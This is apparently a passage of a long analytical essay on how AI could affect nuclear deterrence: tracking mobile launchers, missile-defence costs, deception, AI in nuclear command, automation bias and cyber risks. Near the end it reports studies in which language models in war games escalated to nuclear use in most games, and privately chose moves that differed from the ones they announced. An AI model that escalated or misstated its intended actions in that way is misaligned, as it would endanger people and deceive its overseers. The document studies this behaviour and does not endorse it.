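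Pimpale answers that these studies assume both sides improve at a similar pace, whereas AI might put one of them many years ahead. This is a fair objection to a 20-year forecast. Submarine forces are also vulnerable for a reason that doesn't depend on AI, which is that most countries keep only some of their submarines at sea in peacetime. Britain usually has just one on patrol. A surprise attacker would have to find only a handful of boats at sea, because the rest would be in port. A country worried about this could send more of its submarines to sea long before it could design quieter ones.

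### Mobile launchers

Missile-carrying trucks on land should be easier to find, because radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness, but the record of finding them is poor. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's official survey later found no firm proof that they had destroyed any.

AI could help by analysing images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts can. China displays its launchers in parades, so there are plenty of images for training software to recognise them. Speed matters because a sighting soon goes out of date. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where a satellite detected it twenty minutes earlier. An attacker that couldn't find the launcher again would have to bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads.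 Cutting the delay to ten minutes would shrink that area by three quarters, because the area grows with the square of the distance the launcher could have travelled.

Analysts raised this possibility before the current generation of AI. In FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), the strategist Paul Bracken argued that the United States and others were increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that participants in workshops at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that even a modest improvement in combining data about missiles could make a state feel much less secure.

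The same geometry helps the side that is hiding, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area the attacker must search. Crews can also move at night or between satellite passes, hang netting over roads, and send out decoys that look and behave like launchers. In a crisis, B could attack the satellites, although that would be provocative. Lalwani and Winter-Levy emphasise that most of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology, so a country that is behind in AI can still use them.

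Pimpale accepts that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but points out that Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons. A strike without warning would catch the launchers at known locations, so it would be the easiest kind of attack to carry out. Leaders would also have the least reason to order it, because they would be risking their own cities when nothing was forcing them to. They would be more tempted in a crisis, but by then B would already have dispersed its launchers.

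### Silos, accuracy and the order to retaliate

Silos don't move, so an attacker must hit them precisely and quickly. The technology for doing this has already changed a great deal, with little help from AI. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press analysed an American surprise attack on Russia's land-based forces and bases. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the situation in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. According to Pimpale, their scenario needed 2,890 warheads for 799 targets. That would be nearly four fifths of today's American stockpile. They also made several optimistic assumptions, and Russia's defences were much weaker then than they are now.

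In 2017 Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy could also make an attack on nuclear forces far less deadly to civilians. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of its yield. If a missile lands ten times closer to its target, a warhead with a thousandth of the yield can do the same damage, so 0.3 kilotons could replace 300. Small explosions produce much less fallout. Pimpale estimates that a highly accurate strike could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and thinks some governments would accept that. But the lower figure applies only if the strike works, because missiles from one surviving submarine could kill millions in retaliation. Many bases and command posts are also close to towns.

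Even accurate missiles must arrive before B launches, because A gains nothing by hitting an empty silo. Pimpale thinks B's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a launch, while missiles fired from a submarine near B's coast could arrive in about ten. Attacks on B's leadership or communications, including cyberattacks, might delay a launch further. Pimpale considers striking before B can launch the most achievable part of a first strike and the least dependent on AI.

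An attack on a state's nuclear command system wouldn't necessarily prevent retaliation with the weapons that survive. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which its commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, so a submarine could still launch its missiles after losing contact with London.

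### The attack on Russia's bombers

The one recent large attack on a major power's nuclear-capable forces took place on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service, the SBU, struck several Russian air bases with small explosive drones that it had smuggled into Russia in wooden cabins on trucks. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Russia had been using bombers from these bases to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, but some of these bombers can also carry nuclear missiles. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

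AI had a supporting role. Human pilots steered the drones through Russian mobile phone networks. The SBU said that when some drones lost their signal, software took over and flew them along a planned route to their targets. According to Ukrainian accounts, engineers had trained recognition software on old Soviet bombers in a museum. Outsiders can't tell how many of the hits depended on the software. The attack relied mainly on smuggling, more than a year of planning, and the aircraft being parked in the open at known locations.

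The drone attack was very incomplete as a counterforce strike. Most of the bombers survived, the drones did no harm to Russia's submarines or land-based missiles, and Russia didn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Still, a country with no nuclear weapons destroyed some of the aircraft that a nuclear power relies on, using drones that cost very little compared with a bomber. The attack could have hurt Russia more if it had targeted mobile launchers while they were parked in their garrisons. Winter-Levy draws a different lesson from the attack, that a state could smuggle nuclear devices into a rival's territory in the same way and so retaliate even against a country with perfect missile defences.

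### Missile defence

Missile defences have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them in less than 30 minutes. Decoys make this much harder because a balloon in space, with no air to slow it down, follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons for the price of one interceptor.

Pimpale counts 44 ground-based interceptors in the existing American system, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each incoming missile, and their failures were independent, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping that missile. The system could then engage only 11 missiles, and the chance that at least one got through would be more than one in three. That might be enough against an attack by North Korea, but Russia and China have hundreds of missiles.

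Golden Dome is the American plan for a much larger missile defence, including interceptors in orbit. President Trump ordered work on it in January 2025, and that May he put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish it in about three years. Winter-Levy cites a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for defences that might stop North Korea's missiles, and says they would certainly not stop Russia's. Space-based interceptors are expensive partly because they circle the Earth, so a country needs many in orbit for each one within reach of a launch.

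AI could predict missile paths faster, help tell warheads from decoys, and help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. But software that recognises decoys must be trained on good examples, which would have to come from observing other countries' missile tests. Russia and China have good reason to hide their best decoys, or to fly misleading ones when they know the United States is watching.

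CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* also lists other ways to get past missile defences, including manoeuvring warheads, unusual flight paths, several warheads on one missile, and attacks on the radars and interceptors themselves. American researchers began studying such methods in the early 1950s, about as soon as missile defence existed. Russia is also developing weapons that avoid the usual routes, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly very long distances. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) notes that experts don't expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, even as American defences grow. It describes Burevestnik's effect on stability as ambiguous, because launching the missile early to keep it safe could look like preparation for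 an attack.

### Can AI reverse the economics?

Pimpale replies that these obstacles are mostly matters of cost. If satellites, underwater vehicles and interceptors were cheap enough, an attacker could buy enough of them to overcome the obstacles. The key measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends.

In Pimpale's example, B can build another missile for $1 million, and A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. If B spends $1 billion on a thousand more missiles, A has to spend $10 billion to keep up, so even a much richer country would eventually give up. If AI let A build interceptors for $100,000 while B's costs stayed the same, A could counter those thousand missiles for $100 million, and B could no longer afford to compete.

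The price of an interceptor has to fall a hundredfold for that to happen, but Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and A would break even.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a factor of ten, companies would also have to cut the rest, which is spent on production, by roughly 70% to 80%. That may be possible, because production includes a good deal of engineering and testing. Star trackers, which satellites use to tell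 which way they are pointing, can cost over $100,000 although their parts may cost only a few thousand, and making them in large numbers would lower the price. But no one has shown that the cost of whole weapons would fall as much.

The example also assumes that A needs only one interceptor for each missile. If A has to fire four at each missile and only one in fifty of its orbiting interceptors is within reach, it needs 200 in orbit for every missile B launches. At $100,000 each, that costs $20 million. But if A's first strike destroys 95% of B's missiles on the ground, B has to build twenty, also for $20 million, to launch one more. The two sides' costs are then equal, before counting B's decoys or the weapons A used in its first strike. The price of an interceptor or a missile therefore can't settle the question alone. Missile defence might become affordable for A, but only if A can already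 destroy most of B's force.

A would also need to stay ahead long enough to build a disarming capability. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years once its lead was large enough, and that the United States is currently about seven months ahead of China. The lead might grow if AI speeds up its own development or if laboratories stop leaking their methods to each other. Russia is more exposed than China because it has no leading AI companies. But it could still use freely downloadable models a few years behind the best, and most of the countermeasures don't require even those.

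AI may advance faster than Pimpale assumes. The longer essay expects systems to handle software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, and the models of late 2026 are close to that. But factories, test flights and rocket launches won't speed up as much. Pimpale acknowledges this limit, known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes 70% of a project instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the project still takes 30% of the original time. Even with extremely capable AI, Pimpale expects a new submarine to take five to seven years and satellites at least a year or two.

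### Deception

AI may also help states hide their forces. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, both then at RAND, argued in *Military Deception* (2019) that it could help those who hide more than those who search. They described "fog of war machines" that would plan decoys, false radio traffic and the movements of real forces so that an enemy could not make sense of its sensor data. The hiding side has an important advantage because it knows where its forces are and can study them as closely as it likes. The searcher has to train its software on incomplete data, some of which the other side may have faked.

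Geist developed the argument in a book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), and added a point from computer science that more data doesn't always help, because the number of possible explanations can grow faster than any computer can check them. If one satellite photographs 20 identical launchers and another photographs 20 an hour later, there are more than two billion billion ways to match the two sets. A computer can quickly find the best match between two sets of pictures without trying every possibility, but for three or more sets, no known method is always both fast and certain to find the best answer.

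Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, an admiring review of the book, explains that the mathematical result doesn't settle the question because it concerns the worst case. An attacker might face only easier cases, or be satisfied with an approximate answer. However, B would try to make A's problem as hard as possible. It could test decoys against its own sensors, then add them until the easy cases became rare. Geist thinks even extremely advanced AI may be unable to solve some of these problems, but Winter-Levy doesn't go that far. The argument from deception seems stronger than the one from computing limits, because it requires only that A can't be sure it has solved the problem, not that the problem be unsolvable.

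RAND researchers have since taken up the idea. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), which Geist co-wrote, recommends that American forces look for ways to use AI for deception. ScienceBlog's account of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won*, describes software that would direct swarms of decoys and time troop movements to coincide with gaps in satellite coverage.

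Deception can protect B's forces without deterring A. To be deterred, A has to believe that enough of B's missiles would survive, and a secret decoy programme can't persuade it of that. If B hides its countermeasures too well, A's leaders may trust software output indicating that they have found all of B's missiles. Lalwani thinks a president would doubt such a claim, since nobody could have tested it. Most presidents probably would in most circumstances, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, could make some leaders too confident.

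### When destroying most of them is enough

So far the test has been whether A could escape retaliation completely, but strategists who support damage limitation think this is the wrong test. They hold that a state should try to destroy as many enemy weapons as it can, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also argue that a country that can limit damage to itself makes more believable threats and so deters its enemies better. Winter-Levy describes damage limitation as long-standing US government policy, with less support among academics.

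By this standard, modest improvements in tracking matter a great deal. In the example of 100 launchers, raising the chance of destroying each one from 0.90 to 0.95 still leaves the chance of destroying them all below 1%, but it cuts the average number of surviving missiles from ten to five. If each surviving missile would have hit a city, that improvement saves five cities on average. AI could be valuable to a military planner who thinks this way even if Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that a perfect first strike will remain out of reach.

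Critics answer that no war aim could be worth even a small number of nuclear explosions on one's own cities. A tenth of China's 620 warheads would be 62. They also object that B can't tell a capability for limiting damage from a capability for striking first, since both use the same satellites, accurate missiles and interceptors. No calculation can determine how much damage a government would find unacceptable. Winter-Levy calls this a political question, and the answer would depend on who was in charge and what was at stake. The prospect of AI-assisted attacks therefore creates a problem well before any state can destroy all of another's nuclear forces.

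### Acting on a belief

Because B reacts to what it believes A can do, Pimpale expects AI to influence nuclear policy before anyone has finished the satellites and interceptors, partly by making governments rely more on launch on warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, shares Kimball's worry about AI tracking and adds that the pressure to strike first would be even greater if states also automated parts of their launch decisions.

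B may have trouble finding out whether its fears are justified. If A launched hundreds of satellites, B would see the launches and have years to respond. But if A installs better software to search the pictures it already collects, B may see nothing. Winter-Levy thinks a dangerous gap could open this way without warning. B therefore can't be reassured by the absence of visible preparations, and A can't easily prove that it has made no breakthrough.

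*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries which trust their second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. By that reasoning, a country that feared A's tracking software might automate more of its own warning and launch process to react faster.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't find their own conclusion very comforting, because they expect states to keep their second-strike forces by dispersing launchers and building more warheads and decoys, which would be expensive and would deepen mistrust. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Forces that use their radios less are harder to find but also harder to control, and a government that fears losing contact with them may let lower-ranking officers decide when to launch.

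## Does AI in nuclear command make a mistaken launch more likely?

A government that fears its missiles could be destroyed before launch has a reason to speed up its warning and launch process, and AI is an obvious way to do that. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) argued that AI could hurry decisions and shape what commanders believe while people still give every order, and that this less visible danger may be larger than the familiar one of a machine launching on its own. AI could also prevent some mistakes by helping to identify false warnings, which have caused several of the known scares. Whether it makes a mistaken launch more or less likely overall depends on where states use it and how much people come to trust it.

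### What governments have disclosed

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of American nuclear command, control and communications for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes his statement. Cotton wanted to move toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems themselves. He also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. That promise is harder to keep for informing the decision than for executing it, because a person can make the final choice using only information that software has selected.

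American early-warning systems already detect and track possible missiles automatically, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects that would go further. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to distinguish missiles from other objects by their speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

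Much less is public about Russia and China. Russia inherited a partly automated retaliation system, Perimeter, from the Soviet Union, but hasn't revealed whether it has added AI to the system. China is building much of its early-warning network now, so its engineers could include AI from the start, though that is a guess based on the timing. All three countries are among the seven nuclear-armed states that have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

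In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's statement, or with SIPRI's view that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "directly". Software that predicts when a radar will need repair is in one sense part of NC3, but it has little influence on a launch decision, while software that filters the radar's signals has much more.

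### How often would an alarm be real?

Even a very accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each suspicious event a system examines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm for 1 in 1,000 harmless events.

In a million such events, the system would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would be about 100 of them, and an alarm would still be real only about half the time. The table adds three variations.

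| Chance of attack before the alarm | False alarm rate | What gives the alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One system | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | One system | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | One system | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 each | Two independent systems | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 each | Two systems, the second repeating half of the first one's false alarms | 16% |

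A second independent system helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first. This is why American staff compare satellite data with radar data, and why Petrov's knowledge that ground radars had detected nothing was so valuable in 1983. But the benefit almost disappears if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. Software that merges satellite and radar data could cause that problem if operators mistake one program's error for agreement between two sensors. AI would be safer as an additional check than as a single filter for all the data.

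The third row shows how much depends on what leaders believed beforehand. If a crisis makes them think an attack is a hundred times more likely, an alarm from the same machine goes from probably false to probably real. That is reasonable if they have judged the crisis correctly. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts that Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and that the resulting bias contributed to a scare over a NATO exercise in 1983. A modern program that estimates an opponent's intentions could fail in the same way, and a warning system that worked well would not correct its estimate.

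AI could still improve on present systems. Agahi suggests using it to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to spot unusual sensor readings that suggest faulty equipment. Engineers have plenty of data for these jobs, since countries test missiles, launch space rockets and fire conventional missiles in wars. They have no examples of a large nuclear attack, and hardly any of leaders about to order one. So AI is likely to be better at recognising a missile than at judging whether its launch is the start of a nuclear war, a judgement that also depends on politics.

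Better detection also helps because a government that trusts its sensors not to miss an attack has less reason to fire early on weak evidence. The case for using AI to sort sensor data is therefore fairly strong, provided operators can still see the separate readings.

### When people stop checking

Automation bias is a threat even when the machine works well, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

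If AI reduces the number of false alarms, it makes a mistaken response more likely only if officers' trust in each alarm rises enough to outweigh that reduction. Suppose officers receive 1,000 false alarms and wrongly accept one. If AI cuts the number of false alarms to 100, officers will make more mistakes only if they become more than ten times as likely to believe each one. Some increase in trust would be justified, because an alarm from the better system is more likely to be real.

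No one has measured whether AI in nuclear command makes a mistaken launch more likely, and there are reasons to expect either result. An officer who had watched a system perform perfectly for ten years would, unlike Petrov, see no reason to doubt it, and would have little practice in overruling it. On the other hand, trainers can insert false alarms into exercises, and designers can show how uncertain the software is or make operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. There is also a risk in the other direction, because people sometimes distrust machines too much and might ignore a correct all-clear.

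Errors can also spread from one program to another, which Shanahan calls a cascading effect. For example, one program might mistake a convoy of ordinary trucks for missile launchers. A second might then count launchers leaving their bases and report that an enemy is dispersing its forces. A third, summarising the day's intelligence, might describe signs of preparation for war. A commander who reads all three reports may think that three sources agree, when they all rest on the same mistake. Shanahan adds that the first program may belong to an ordinary intelligence unit, so the people making nuclear decisions might not know that AI was involved.

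Conventional war offers some evidence. According to Agahi, the US military used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents the strike as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. But bad intelligence also misled targeting staff in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military office. The Minab strike is good evidence that fast targeting needs careful checking, but weaker evidence that AI made people careless.

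### Who gets the extra minutes?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it would give leaders more time. Staff use part of a missile's half-hour flight to compare data and decide what it means. If software reduced that work from five minutes to one, the president would have four more minutes to think, ask questions or call the other side's leader.

AI can give leaders more time to decide, but the benefit is limited because satellites already detect a launch soon after it happens and software cannot lengthen the missile's flight. AI can save even less time when the missile comes from a submarine near the coast, which is when leaders need extra time most.

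The organisation must also give the extra minutes to the person deciding. Commanders could instead use them to offer more elaborate attack options, or to complete a launch earlier to protect more silo missiles. Cotton's phrase about accelerating human decision-making could mean that a president receives good information sooner or that a president has to decide sooner. If a rival speeds up its own launch process in response, both sides may end up with less time. Shanahan concludes that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

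Automated systems can go wrong quickly when they react to one another. In the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs helped wipe out about a trillion dollars of market value within minutes, though prices soon recovered. The comparison applies mainly to systems that, like those trading programs, act without waiting for approval, whereas a warning program can only report. It would apply much more closely if two states let their warning software put forces on alert automatically, with each side's preparations setting off the other's.

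### Drafting the president's options

AI could help military planners draft a president's nuclear options, estimate their effects and adapt them as targets move. This would be useful if a war didn't go as planned.

If software drafts a president's list of options, it has a good deal of influence over the choice. If it leaves out a course of action, a president with six minutes to decide probably won't think of it. If it gives a precise estimate for a limited nuclear strike and only a vague one for waiting, the strike may look safer. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text and images, in assessments used to draft nuclear options.

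Human planners have also offered presidents bad choices. The American war plan of 1961 gave President Kennedy little besides an enormous attack, which would have struck China even if China was not in the war. Software could suggest conventional or diplomatic responses that planners had ignored, especially if staff used it in peacetime, when they had months to examine the results. The danger is greatest when software generates new options during a crisis, because nobody has time to check what is missing.

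### Fakes and intruders

An opponent, or a third party hoping to start a war between two others, could also feed false information into the process. Shanahan gives the example of fake audio or video of a leader making a statement in a crisis. Intruders could alter the data a program learns from, or find out which signals it misreads and imitate them.

Faking a whole missile attack would be difficult because the signals would have to reach satellites and radars at the right times and agree with one another. No government is likely to launch missiles because of a video. But a faker might be able to raise the risk without interfering with the warning system. If false reports convinced leaders that war was close, they would move from the first row of the table to the third, and an ordinary false alarm would look convincing. The alarm would still have to occur by coincidence while leaders believed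 the reports, unless the faker could cause it as well. Leaders can reduce the risk by contacting the other side directly and by giving less weight to information that only recently became public.

Cyberattacks on NC3 are a more direct threat. Much of the American system is old, which has given it some accidental protection. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a network that carries nuclear messages. Hays explains that replacing analogue equipment with digital should make the system faster and more resilient, but also exposes it to new attacks through software, radio signals and suppliers. Keeping the system off the internet is not enough to protect it. In the Stuxnet attack, which became public in 2010, American and Israeli malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, even though the plant's control network was not connected to the internet.

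Advanced AI makes this problem more urgent because current models can find large numbers of software flaws. Defenders can use the same models on their own systems, with the advantage that they can inspect the code. But they must fix the flaws without breaking anything, which takes a long time in a system that must not fail. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed or hasn't yet fixed. Defenders may be better off after several years, but the period while old systems are being replaced could be dangerous.

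An intruder would find it hard to launch a missile, because that requires valid codes and, in most systems, crews who turn keys or carry out other physical steps. Disabling a sensor or cutting a communications link would be easier. The victim's leaders might then wonder whether the failure was the first stage of an attack, and whether they would lose the ability to retaliate if they waited. Even a spy who only wanted to read messages could cause this fear, because the same break-in could be used to prepare for sabotage.

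Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) that tested what people do when they can exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The players were military officers, government officials and academics from several countries. In a tense crisis, many players who could exploit such a weakness did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with a cyber weapon also launched a nuclear attack. Players in a game risk nothing, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often real leaders would attack. The more worrying result is that experienced people chose to interfere with nuclear command at all, when its failure could have frightened the other side into firing.

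### Shared sensors and networks

Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. American warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. An enemy in a conventional war would therefore have reason to blind them, but Washington might see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. China's DF-26 missile poses a similar problem because it can carry either kind of warhead. If the United States destroyed some DF-26 launchers to protect its ships, China might think it was losing its nuclear force.

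AI could deepen entanglement because it works best with a lot of data from many sources. The Pentagon wants to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services in one network, and Hays says that work on NC3 has to fit that plan. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many more ordinary military systems feed information into them or could. Shanahan thinks the boundary between nuclear and conventional systems is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states. If one AI program helps choose targets for conventional missiles and also supplies data to nuclear warning staff, an enemy who disables it to hinder the missile strikes will also cut off that data.

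But sharing has advantages. A network with hundreds of sensors is harder to blind than one with a few, and ordinary radars can provide the independent check that was so valuable in the earlier calculation. Attacks on shared systems also don't always escalate. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a radar near Armavir, in southern Russia, that was part of the country's early-warning network for nuclear missiles. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it knew who had attacked and had no other sign that a nuclear strike was coming. The same damage during a war with the United States would have been much more alarming.

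### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how AI might behave as an adviser by having it manage simulated nuclear crises. They have mainly tested large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and used in chatbots.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most dramatic results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

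In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces in a region rather than an enemy's homeland. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its own level of force only 25% of the time. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but none ever did. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

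Three choices of action became all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the game's accident rule raised it. Under that rule, any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the player intended. With ten such actions, the chance of at least one accident would be between 40% and 80%. Payne picked those probabilities, so they don't measure how often real accidents happen. They do show why a plan to stop just below all-out war is dangerous, because it leaves so little room for error.

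The rules explain much of the escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a larger gap gained it more. A big enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they had evidence that restraint lost territory. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Making concessions was therefore usually bad play. Payne also made one of the two leaders inclined to take risks and told some players that their opportunity might never return. It is also hard to tell how much of GPT-5.2's change was due to the deadline itself, because there were only 21 games and the deadlines came with their own scenarios.

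Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test and got a much less alarming result. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

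In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline in Payne's study, but almost never recommended them in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because the first result counts games and the second counts individual recommendations. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in nearly half the games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules, the opponents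 and the memory of earlier turns, so neither result should be read as a fixed property of the model.

The models also gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. On escalation prompts, a model gave the same answer in all five attempts only 43% of the time, and for 24% of these prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of the variation arose because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows some randomness. A military could reduce the randomness, but that would make the answers more consistent without showing whether they were good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation prompts and also recommended nuclear use most often.

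The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added pressure did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The added sentences, which described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike, increased the rate by at most eight percentage points. Differences between countries aren't necessarily errors, since some states do rely more on early nuclear threats. But a staff officer using such a model to predict an enemy's behaviour would need to know whether its answer came from current evidence or from the enemy's reputation.

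When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, mostly to combine options or attach conditions, such as pursuing diplomacy while holding force in reserve. The fixed list had hidden those answers, and a bad list of machine-made options could hide a sensible choice from a president in the same way.

Neither study compared the models with people facing the same decisions. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using an earlier generation of models and a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts and changed with the scenario. Payne notes that the models also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. The comparison is useful as a record of older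 models, but newer ones may be better or worse, and experts may take more risks in a game than in office.

A language model's play in a game shows how that version tends to act under those instructions and rules. Small changes in the set-up can change its recommendation, which is fair evidence against treating it as a neutral adviser. The game provides little evidence about software that sorts radar signals, which does a different job and learns from different data. It also provides little evidence about whether a real command system would launch by mistake, since that system includes officers, procedures, codes and a leader who can refuse. A more informative test would give experienced staff the same crisis with and without an AI assistant, then compare the options they send to the leader and how often they catch planted errors.

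### Perimeter and automatic threats

A state could go much further and let a machine help start retaliation. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership in Moscow. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service.

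Perimeter is only partly automatic, because a person makes the last decision. It also requires explosions on the ground, so a false radar warning alone would not be enough to trigger it. Leaders who trust it have less reason to launch before an attack lands, and in that respect it could be safer than launch on warning. Its main weakness is that an accidental explosion or a terrorist bomb, together with a communications failure, might look like an attack that had killed the leadership.

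Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system of its own, because faster and stealthier weapons could destroy its command system before it could retaliate. But American submarines already make retaliation very hard to prevent. If communication with them is the weak point, more durable radio links would help without giving launch authority to a machine.

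More disturbingly, a state could automate its weapons in order to make threats. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed opponent may not be believed, since carrying out the threat could be suicidal. An automated system wouldn't take that risk into account unless someone programmed it to. In principle, handing the decision to a machine could therefore make the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve.

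Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain, on 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 in early 2024 and 117 members of parliament later that year. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, President Putin gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft. In another, he explicitly threatened a nuclear attack and kept control of the decision to launch. In a third, AI would automatically launch at least one nuclear weapon if Russian sensors detected NATO using missiles or strike aircraft.

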